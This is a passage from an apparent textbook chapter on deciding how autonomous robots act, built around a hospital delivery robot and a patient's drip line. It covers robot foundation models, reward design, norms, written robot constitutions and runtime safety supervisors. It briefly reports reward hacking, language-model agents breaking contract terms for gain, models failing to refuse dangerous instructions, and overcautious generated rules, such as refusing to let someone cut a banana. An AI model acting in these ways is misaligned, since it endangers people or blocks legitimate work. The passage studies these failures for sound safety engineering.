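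Suppose the delivery robot learned from recordings of porters steering it past beds and laundry bags. The camera image contains the drip line, but no porter in the recordings had to avoid one. The policy may well produce the movement that suited a laundry bag, which would take the robot around the patient and over the line. Engineers can't rule out other movements by inspecting the policy's parameters, θ.

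### Large pretrained models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts out as a network trained on images and text, mostly from the web. Further training on robot data teaches it to produce movements. One of the newer ones is π0.7, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain, it gets from an instruction to a movement in five steps:

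1. A high-level model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller ones, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give these.
2. An image generator can draw what the cameras should show shortly afterwards if all goes well.
3. A network with about four billion parameters takes in the instruction, any such picture, the positions of the robot's joints and up to four camera views, with a few seconds of earlier images.
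4. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 motor commands, or one second of movement on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces a new batch from newer images.

The designers chose the training data and how to label it. They included slow and failed attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, and when the robot is in use they always ask it for the highest quality and no mistakes. The robot chooses where to grip a particular fridge door only when it is in front of the fridge. Its movements also depend on the random starting numbers, so it may not move in exactly the same way twice in the same scene.

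A team that tests a robot only under familiar conditions may not see that some of its training data matters. In 2025, Physical Intelligence retrained an earlier model, π0.5, with parts of the data left out. Without the web data, the robot still followed instructions 86% of the time under familiar conditions, but under unfamiliar ones the rate fell from 94% to 80%. Without the data from stationary robots in many other homes, both rates fell, to 66% under familiar conditions and 33% under unfamiliar ones.

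### How well the pretrained models cope

Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% for tasks in π0.7's training data, and 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or for tasks on a robot that had never done them. In one test, the model folded shirts using a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry-folding data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, steering the same arms through the task for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%.

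π0.7 could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when it received only the overall instruction, but it succeeded when a person talked it through each step. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the task was. The training data included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and others of a different arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues accept that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks the model has met before. This matters to anyone who must judge whether a situation is novel, because even the makers may be unable to check whether the training data covered it.

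Homes are a harder test than a single appliance. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company, published results for its Helix 2.5 model from 30 homes that it had kept out of the training data. Humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version that was not pretrained on recordings of human behaviour completed the task in 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that Figure did not adapt the model from one house to the next.

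A robot's success rate can vary sharply between tasks that look alike to a person. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a humanoid using Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of tests at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. With another pair of hands, it picked objects from a shelf in 76.3% of tests and from the floor in 45.7%. DeepMind has since released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable model of this kind.

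The largest comparison across developers is much less encouraging. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLAs and three general AI models in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Staff made up tasks from whatever objects were at hand, then ran two systems on each task, one after the other, without knowing which was which. In 5,699 such comparisons, no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories. On tasks that people had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, 30.7% of attempts succeeded, and on those rated 9 or 10, 0.4% did.

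Some of the researchers had also helped build MolmoAct2, which outperformed the other four VLAs in every category. The comparisons were blind, which limits how much their involvement could have biased the ranking. Their involvement also doesn't explain why all the systems did badly.

The same VLAs did far better after further training on 100 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of attempts with a single research arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot. But a model's success at one task did not reliably predict its success at another. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 put the marker in its holder in 88% of attempts but never opened the drawer. On a walking humanoid, none of the five models completed any of five tasks in 625 attempts.

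A success rate also doesn't show how an attempt went wrong. In a laptop-closing task, the model G0.5 began lowering the lid in all 25 attempts but got it halfway down only once. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 attempts and fully closed in seven. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which gave each model 20 attempts per task on a low-cost robot arm, sorts failures into unstable grips, endlessly repeated movements, actions that don't match the state of the task, and imprecise positioning.

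Other failures come from missing memory or common sense. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), none of five models exceeded 30% on any task. None could handle an object that had gone out of view, because they could not use earlier images. π0.7, which was not among the five, does take in earlier images, so newer models may do better. Models with different designs also tended to fail in the same ways, which is more worrying for designers because using a second model to check the first would then give less protection than an independent check normally does.

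Small changes can also affect a robot's behaviour. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that these models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting or background. Remounting the delivery robot's camera may therefore change its behaviour more than replacing the corridor lights. In *RoboLab*'s (2026) simulated tests, success also varied with how specifically people worded the same instruction.

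One alternative is to have a general AI model write a control program while the robot works, and revise it when something fails. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that this method had a success rate of 26.3% on multi-step tasks of kinds included in a benchmark's training data and 28.1% on kinds left out of it. A learned policy did worse on the kinds left out. The method's success rates are low, but they did not fall on unfamiliar tasks. It also helps whoever must account for the robot's acts, because engineers can read the program afterwards, unlike the model that wrote it.

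### The patient in the corridor, five times

Most of these tests involved handling objects, so their success rates don't measure how likely the hospital's delivery robot is to harm the patient. They do suggest how much confidence to put in the last row of this comparison, which assumes the same corridor, cabinet and sensors in every row.

| Mechanism | Settled only in the corridor | Likely result | What could change it |
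|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Which rule applies | The robot stops and waits, without alerting a nurse | A rule that sends an alert if an obstacle doesn't move |
| Planning over a model | The route | The robot takes the gap and crosses the drip line | A sensor that puts the line on the map |
| Layered reactions | How avoiding the patient and heading for the ward combine | The robot swerves around the patient and crosses the line | A sensor for thin objects, connected to the avoidance layer |
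| Learned policy | Which training examples the scene resembles | Probably the same as for a laundry bag, so it crosses the line | Demonstrations with people and tubing on the floor |
| Large pretrained model | How the image and the instruction combine | It may stop for the patient, or carry on to the ward | An instruction to stop for people on the floor, or further training, though neither is certain to work |

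The simplest robot does the least damage, but only because it stands still, which happens to be safe for a patient on a drip. A better sensor would help the planner and the layered robot more than cleverer software would. Only the pretrained model has much chance of recognising, without special preparation, that the tube is attached to the patient's arm, since its web data probably included pictures of drips. However, its behaviour would also be the hardest for its makers to guarantee.

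### Three levels of autonomous operation

The choice of mechanism doesn't settle how much the robot decides. In a paper on robots that keep learning, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, distinguish three levels of autonomous operation:

- **Achieving set tasks.** People set the goal, and the system finds the best way to reach it. The delivery robot receives a ward number and works out a route.
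- **Choosing sub-goals.** People still set the final task, but the system divides it up, sets itself smaller tasks and builds skills that it can combine later. A delivery robot might practise opening a stiff door because several routes to the wards pass through it.
- **Open-ended learning.** The system's standing assignment is to learn as much as possible. Signals based on novelty, surprise or growing competence lead it to new goals, and those goals lead to new skills.

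At the first level, designers use prescriptive rules to determine what a system does. At the second, they use general heuristics to determine only the form of its behaviour, leaving open which goals it will set itself. π0.7 falls somewhere between the two. Its high-level model chooses the next step in cleaning a kitchen, but it learned to do so from examples of steps that people had labelled or dictated.

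Van Lier and colleagues think full open-ended learning is far from what applied robotics needs, since most applied systems have a specific purpose. They think its techniques could still help a robot whose tasks are vague or whose surroundings keep changing. A hospital would need to use these techniques carefully, because a signal that rewards novelty would draw the robot towards anything unusual, such as a drip line across a corridor.

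The paper also ties autonomy closely to learning. It argues that making independent decisions usually leads a system to learn and modify itself, while merely automated systems cannot learn and so cannot solve problems intelligently. Remote Agent does not fit this view well, because it made a new plan when it could not switch off the camera, even though it learned nothing in flight. A robot can reach the first level with software that does not change after its makers test it.

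### Learning before and after delivery

If learning stops before release, the makers have one set of numbers θ to test. They can copy it to every robot, and each logged delivery adds evidence about the same policy. The robot may still update its map or store recent images, but these are part of its readings *o*, and the rule that turns readings into actions stays the same.

Learning after delivery changes that rule. Let θ₀ be the version that the makers tested, *d*ₖ what the robot experiences on day *k*, and *U* the method that updates the policy. Then

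θₖ₊₁ = *U*(θₖ, *d*ₖ).

After 100 days, the policy depends on θ₀ and on 100 days of experience that the robot had not yet had when its makers tested it. To predict what the robot will do, they would also have to predict what will happen to it. Suppose night staff often leave cables on the floor and wave the robot across them. It may learn that thin things on the floor are safe to cross, and so become more likely to drive over the drip line than it was when it left the factory. An identical robot on a tidier ward would learn something else, so a good record on one ward would be weaker evidence about the other. The philosopher Andreas Matthias based an argument about responsibility on this loss of control.

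A robot's purpose partly limits what it can learn. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a robot with a specific purpose works in a limited range of settings, though its makers still can't fully anticipate what it will learn there. A general-purpose robot's settings aren't limited in this way.

The *RoboColosseum* tests suggest that further training can change how models rank. On the single research arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs before training on the new tasks and first afterwards. The two rankings used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so training may not account for the whole reversal. Still, a buyer who relied on the first ranking would have passed over the model that did best in the second.

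A robot that never learns after delivery will make the same mistake at every drip line. Its makers can correct this without having the robot change its own policy while it works. They can collect recordings from the wards, train a new version elsewhere, test it, and send it to all the robots at once. Customers are starting to do some of this themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets them upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest model and run the result on their robots. The company also plans to keep updating the underlying models. A robot may therefore run several versions over time, and each needs its own tests.

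As the Remote Agent flight approached, a board of senior team members reviewed every proposed change to the software, down to the individual lines of code. It rejected six of the last ten changes because a known bug that operators could work around seemed safer than a fix that nobody had time to test fully. In contrast, a robot that learns on the ward changes its own software every day without this kind of review.

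## Stating the robot's purpose so that it carries over to new cases

A robot whose software never changes after it ships still depends on the objective its designers gave it. The delivery robot's planner scores each route by its length and clearance. In tests with parked beds, closed doors and visitors, the route with the best score was always one the designers would have chosen, so they had no reason to doubt the scoring.

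Suppose they had also written a version with a heavy charge for driving over tubing. No test included tubing on the floor, so both versions would have produced the same routes every time. However many tests the robot passed, the results could not show which version matched what the designers meant. The routes differ only when the robot meets the patient on the drip. (From here on, assume the robot has a camera that can detect the line.)

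*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) puts this in symbols. For an action *a* in a state *s*, let R̂(*s*, *a*) be the stated reward and R\*(*s*, *a*) the true one. The gap between them is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = R̂(*s*, *a*) − R\*(*s*, *a*),

and a policy's misalignment is the average size of this gap over the states and actions it visits. In testing, the robot never visited a state with tubing on the floor, so its measured misalignment could be zero while the gap in the corridor was large.

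The order of events makes such gaps likely. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer states preferences before the agent learns about its environment and chooses a policy.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the environments the designer had in mind. The paper compares this to conversation, where listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

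Their method describes each route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as metres travelled or metres of grass crossed. Multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results gives the route's reward, *w*ᵀφ(ξ). The designer has true weights *w*\* in mind but writes down stated weights *w̃*, after thinking about a training environment *M̃*. The method assumes that designers make mistakes, but are more likely to state weights that lead to good behaviour in *M̃*, as judged by the true weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any candidate *w* is the true set of weights:

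*P*(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β *w*ᵀφ̃) *P*(*w*) / *Z̃*(*w*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The other symbols are:

- **φ̃**, the average features of the robot's routes when it follows the stated weights in the training environment. The product *w*ᵀφ̃ measures how good that behaviour is if *w* is right.
- **β**, how good the robot assumes the designer to be at stating objectives. If β is 0, the robot learns nothing from the statement.
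- ***P*(*w*)**, the prior, which is how plausible *w* was before the designer stated anything.
- ***Z̃*(*w*)**, the total of exp(β *w*ᵀφ̃) over every objective the designer could have stated. Dividing by it removes the advantage of weights that simply give every route a high score.

If the training environment has no tubing, the tubing entry in φ̃ is zero, so the weight on tubing drops out of *w*ᵀφ̃. It also drops out of *Z̃*(*w*), because no stated objective could have sent the robot over tubing there. So unless the prior ties the tubing weight to the others, the robot is as uncertain about that weight after reading the objective as before, though it has learned a good deal about how the designer weighs length against clearance.

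This uncertainty has to affect the choice of route. Maximising the expected reward would amount to planning with the average of the candidate weights, however widely they varied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and pick the route whose worst score is highest:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of (min over sampled *w* of *w*ᵀφ(ξ)).

They found it more robust to take the worst case separately at each step of the route. It is then enough for one candidate in the sample to penalise lava and another to penalise some other hazard, whereas a worst case over the whole route needs a single candidate that penalises both.

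### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. The designer wants the robot to arrive quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but forgets that lava might exist. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava cell.

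In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of ground, including lava, but the stated weight on lava was arbitrary. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a system exploits a stand-in for the real goal, as when a boat in a racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The robot in this version had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.

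Two harder versions had no lava indicator. Each cell produced 50 numbers, and the designer aimed for rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted these rewards directly to the numbers from 1,000 sample cells. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

A robot that followed the stated objective literally drove into lava in all four versions. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava in the two simple versions and did about as well in the version with raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target and the robot then reasoned only about the labels. Designers of the delivery robot could make the same mistake. If its camera software must label everything as a bed, a door, a person or floor,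 it will probably label the drip line as floor, and the robot can't recover the lost information by reasoning about objectives later.

Lavaland is much simpler than a hospital. The researchers picked the stated weights or drew them at random, so the experiments don't show how well the model of a fallible designer fits the mistakes real designers make. The method also fails if no candidate objective is close to the true one, and it must solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in a complicated building.

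### What caution costs

A delivery example shows how much a robot's choice of route depends on its attitude to risk. The direct route to the ward has a penalty of 5, and a detour has a penalty of 7. A broken medicine bottle has spilled on the direct route. The designers tested the robot on wet floors but never on spilled medicine. The spill may be harmless syrup, which adds a penalty of 0, or a toxic drug that the wheels would carry onto the ward, which adds a penalty of 10.

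| How the robot treats the spill | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated objective literally | 5 | 7 | Drives through |
| Expected cost, 50% chance of the penalty | 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 7 | Detours |
| Expected cost, 10% chance of the penalty | 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 | 7 | Drives through |
| Worst case | 5 + 10 = 15 | 7 | Detours |

A robot that minimises expected cost changes its decision at a probability of 20%. None of the tests included such a spill, so the robot's estimate of that probability comes directly from the prior, which somebody has to choose.

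Worst-case planning doesn't fully avoid that choice, because the plan still depends on which candidates are sampled. If each of 20 sampled candidates has a 10% chance of penalising the spill, there is a 12% chance that none of them does, and the robot then drives through it.

Worst-case planning also makes a robot much less useful, because the robot avoids the unfamiliar situations that its makers gave it autonomy to handle. Suppose each route has an unfamiliar patch, and the penalty for failing to deliver is 12. The worst-case totals are now 15 and 17, so the robot stays in the pharmacy. But if each patch has a 10% chance of incurring its penalty, the expected totals are only 6 and 8. A hospital is full of things that no test included, such as balloons, a new floor mat or a child's scooter, and nearly all of them are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would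 avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as firmly as unforeseen lava.

With this method, investigators can still trace much of the robot's behavior to its designers, who chose the stated weights, the training environment, the prior, β and the rule for handling risk. If the robot spreads a toxic drug across a ward because the prior gave such spills a 10% chance, investigators can find that number and ask who set it, provided someone kept a record.

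### Later versions of the idea

In the first successor, the robot asks the designer questions instead of relying on one statement of its purpose. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is building a program to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first objective counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks a $7 daytime non-stop flight, and she thinks she has finished. On the next trip it books an overnight flight, because she never added a penalty for those.

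The new method asks her to choose between two objectives, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her answer shows how she feels about flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, questions that used small sets of randomly chosen objectives gave better results than the original method after as few as five questions. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further.

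These questions help with things that the program had no reason to choose in training, but only if those things were in the training environment. Two objectives that differ only in how they treat tubing lead to the same behaviour in a building without tubing, so someone still has to think of putting tubing on the floor.

Recent work builds the caution into training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the true reward could be any function whose correlation with the stated one is *r*, and trains the policy for the worst of them. In one variant, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets engineers see which features leave the policy vulnerable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* aims to weaken the learning signal wherever the stated reward is likely to be far off. These methods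 require designers to choose *r* or a measure of uncertainty instead of a prior over weights. If they estimate *r* from corridors like the ones they tested, the estimate will not account for drip lines.

### Contracts have gaps too

Employers also give incomplete instructions, usually without harm. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) discusses a 2019 comparison of stated rewards to contracts by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. A contract that tried to provide for every event would be complex and strange, so real contracts leave things out, and law and custom supply the missing terms. A hospital porter's contract doesn't mention drip lines, but most porters would know not to pull one out, and one who did could hardly use the omission as a defence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore urged researchers to build AI that can fill gaps from the norms around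 it, as people do.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a way to find those norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. For example, if porters always wait outside a drawn curtain even when they're in a hurry, a robot could infer a norm, because the porters' own wishes don't explain the waiting. This should work best for everyday norms, because a robot would have few chances to watch people handle unusual situations, such as getting a trolley past a patient lying on the floor.

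AI models still have trouble picking up unstated norms. *NormGym* (2026) placed each AI agent among others that followed a norm it had not been told about. Claude Opus 5 both completed its task and followed the norm in 55.3% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. Newer models may do better, but a porter starts the job already knowing many such norms from a lifetime of experience.

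The comparison with contracts also fails on incentives, because a porter who ignores a norm risks a reprimand, dismissal or a lawsuit, while the robot has nothing to lose. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then acted under them. The agents left out contingencies they could have included, and broke the terms when doing so benefited them. The study concludes that compliance will need real institutional incentives. For a robot, those incentives would have to apply to its maker or the hospital, which can then change the robot.

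Timing is another difference. A court can decide months after a dispute what a contract implied, but the delivery robot has to work out what its instructions imply before it reaches the line.

Less of a robot's behavior can be attributed to its designer when the robot relies on norms than when it follows a stated objective. The designer chooses the training data and the method for inferring norms, but the norms themselves come from the people the robot observes. If the robot learns from night staff that cables are safe to cross, its behavior is partly explained by people who didn't know they were teaching it.

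### Written principles for robots

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it was given the norm in words, so an obvious step is to write the norms down. Isaac Asimov did this in fiction in 1942 with his Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. As late as 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build such laws into a machine because the laws were in English, but models that read English have since removed that obstacle.

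Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe Google DeepMind's version. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place in front of every request to the robot's model. The team generated many of the rules automatically:

1. Start with an ordinary picture of a home or office, taken from a robot's or a person's camera.
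2. Have a model suggest a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and have an image generator draw it.
3. Have the model write good, neutral and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Merge the rules, adding a new one only if the list doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
5. Have a model look for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule, and repeat.

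The last step deals with cases like a surgical robot that refuses to save a patient because surgery would injure a human being. Under an amended law, the robot must minimise harm instead.

To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of tests based on pictures, hospital injury reports and science fiction. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether an instruction broke the rules, and the score was how often its answers matched people's. In a hostile version, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

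| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The averages greatly overstate how much the long constitutions help an ordinary robot. In normal use, the best one scores 2.6 percentage points higher than Asimov's three laws of robotics and 4.1 points higher than no constitution. The second comparison is slightly unfair, because without a constitution the model had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The model already had most of the good judgement, and the long texts matter mainly when that judgement fails. The longest is about the length of a novel, so few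 hospital managers would read it before approving it.

Individual rules can also have unintended effects. One model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects. Another generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would stop the delivery robot at the first closed door. Sermanet and colleagues note that a healthcare facility might want such a rule. They say that no perfect constitution exists and that people should review and edit the text for each setting.

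The hospital would need to write rules specific enough to guide the robot but general enough to cover new cases. "Protect people's well-being" leaves nearly every decision to the model, while "do not drive over drip lines" leaves out oxygen tubes and monitor cables. "Do not touch or cross anything attached to a person" covers all three, as well as equipment the rule's author has never seen. But the robot still has to notice that something is attached to a person.

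### How well current models follow safety rules

The models have struggled to notice danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit such as a robot's maximum load. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. On video, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27 points lower and GPT-5's was 40 points lower. When models had to point to objects in a picture while respecting the robot's limits, they broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

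Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to estimate, from the videos, the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury, and it was off by 0.75 seconds on average. At half a metre per second, the delivery robot travels almost 40 centimetres in that time, enough to reach a drip line it should have stopped for. Smaller, faster models, the kind that fit on board a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

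*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this Google DeepMind planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure.

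Tests by other groups in autumn 2026 are less reassuring. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll. None refused any of the other three instructions more than once in 20 attempts, although these could have endangered people in the room, for instance through fire. The models seem to recognise cruel-looking instructions much more readily than merely dangerous ones.

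Harmless instructions can also lead to unsafe actions. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water and that GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. As with the drip line, the danger in the milk case came from an object along the way that had nothing to do with the task. They propose adding three safety checks that use the same written policy as the robot's planner. If the people who wrote the policy forgot about power strips, all three checks might miss the hazard.

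Written principles give investigators more to work with than inferred norms do. A written rule has an author and a date, and Sermanet and colleagues had their model cite the rule behind each verdict. But the wording explains only part of what a robot does. If a constitution forbids crossing anything attached to a person and the robot still crosses a person's drip line, the cause is the model's training or the camera, which people other than the rule's author chose.

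A good benchmark score also doesn't settle what a particular robot may do in a particular building, as *ARC* (2026) points out when it proposes further layers of certification. The hospital and the robot's maker have to decide that. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, forbids using it for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example. A company that let this model decide how to move past patients would be ignoring the developer's written warning, and that choice would be easy to trace.

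## Setting limits, recognising the unfamiliar and falling back safely

The robot's model may miss the drip line or fail to apply a written rule about it, so the designers also need safeguards that work when the model is wrong. For example, they can set in advance how fast the robot may approach the patient and what it will do if it gets stuck.

Some of this protection has to operate while the robot is working. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, notes that safety standards usually require conclusive evidence, before release, that a system can cope with any critical mishap. For aircraft, the required failure rate is about one in a billion hours. Sifakis argues that designers of autonomous systems can't supply such evidence because the systems' surroundings change unpredictably. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes the same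 view of machines with learned components and proposes adding a software layer that checks their actions during operation.

### Where and when the robot may work

A robot's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which it was designed and approved. The delivery robot's domain might be carrying sealed boxes of medicine on the mapped floors of one hospital when they are dry and the lights are working. On the car industry's six-level scale of automation, a Level 4 car drives itself only in limited areas or special circumstances, so it always has an operating domain.

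The robot needs a way to check each limit of its domain. It can compare its position with the edge of the map, but it can't keep to dry floors unless it has a sensor for water or someone reports the spill. Without either, it can leave its domain and keep working as normal.

Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, could not reliably recognise construction zones. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban is a crude limit, since most of a freeway has no roadworks, but a car can use a map to tell where it applies.

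An operating domain also can't exclude every novel situation, because its limits describe only conditions that somebody thought of. The patient on the drip is lying on a dry, well-lit floor that is on the robot's map, so the robot is still within its domain even though its makers never considered this situation.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Inside the domain, designers can add a runtime supervisor, a simple program that overrides the main decision-maker when the robot is about to cross a safety limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

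- **A high-performance controller** does the normal work. It may be complex or learned, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- **A high-assurance controller** is simple enough to verify. It keeps the robot safe, even if the robot then does its job slowly or not at all.
- **A decision module** examines each action that the complex controller proposes and decides which of the two controllers is in charge.

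To see why this works, let *K* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot repeats the following cycle many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action *a* for the current state *s*.
2. The decision module predicts the next state, *s*′, if the robot takes that action.
3. If *s*′ is in *K*, the robot takes the action.
4. If *s*′ is outside *K*, the simple controller takes over.

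A robot that starts in *K* stays there, because step 3 lets through only actions that keep it in *K* and the simple controller, by definition, never takes it out of *K*. This holds for any complex controller, whether it is a route planner, a network with billions of parameters or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. The main controller can be a human pilot, and the safety controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

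Designers can make a robot's limits predictable this way even if its actions are not. An inspector checking whether the robot can leave *K* has to examine the simple controller and the decision module, but can ignore the part whose workings nobody can interpret.

### Stopping in time

For the delivery robot, the simple controller can be a program that applies the brakes. Half a metre per second is slow for a long corridor, so suppose the hospital wants the robot to travel at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The supervisor must then ensure the robot can always stop within the stretch of floor its camera shows to be clear.

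If the robot moves at speed *v* and its brakes take hold after a delay *t*, it covers a distance *vt* before it starts to slow down. Braking at a constant rate *b* takes a further *v*²/(2*b*). With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres.

Now suppose that glare from a polished floor cuts the camera's clear view to 0.8 metres. The robot must slow down until its stopping distance fits, so the supervisor solves

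0.2*v* + *v*²/3 = 0.8,

which gives a speed of about 1.28 metres per second. An engineer would round this down to 1.27, because at exactly 1.28 the robot would need two millimetres more than it has.

If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the stopping distance at full speed rises to 1.8 metres. The formula assumes that the obstacle stays still. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop from full speed, and a visitor walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 1.7 metres in that time, so they need about 2.7 metres of clear floor between them. Someone has to decide which of these cases the supervisor must guarantee against. That decision is easy to write down and sign, so it is easier to trace than most of what happens inside a learned policy.

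### Gaps in the guarantee

The supervisor can protect people only while it is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module or the safety controller, the guarantee no longer holds. One remedy for the delivery robot would be brakes that engage automatically unless the supervisor signals every cycle to keep them released.

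A simple backup controller can be hard to prove safe if it does anything more elaborate than braking. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that proof, so the backup controller may be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

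Designers also need a rule for handing control back to the complex controller. Without one, a moment of glare would leave the robot moving slowly for the rest of its shift. If the rule hands control back too readily, the robot will jerk between two speeds whenever the light flickers. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) describes a framework for building such supervisors into robots with many interacting parts. The framework includes a safe way to switch back so that the robot loses as little performance as possible.

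Tests on real hardware can expose mistaken assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including some on collisions and grip force, and built monitors to check them during operation. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. In the experiments, requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation also ran into the limits of the physical equipment.

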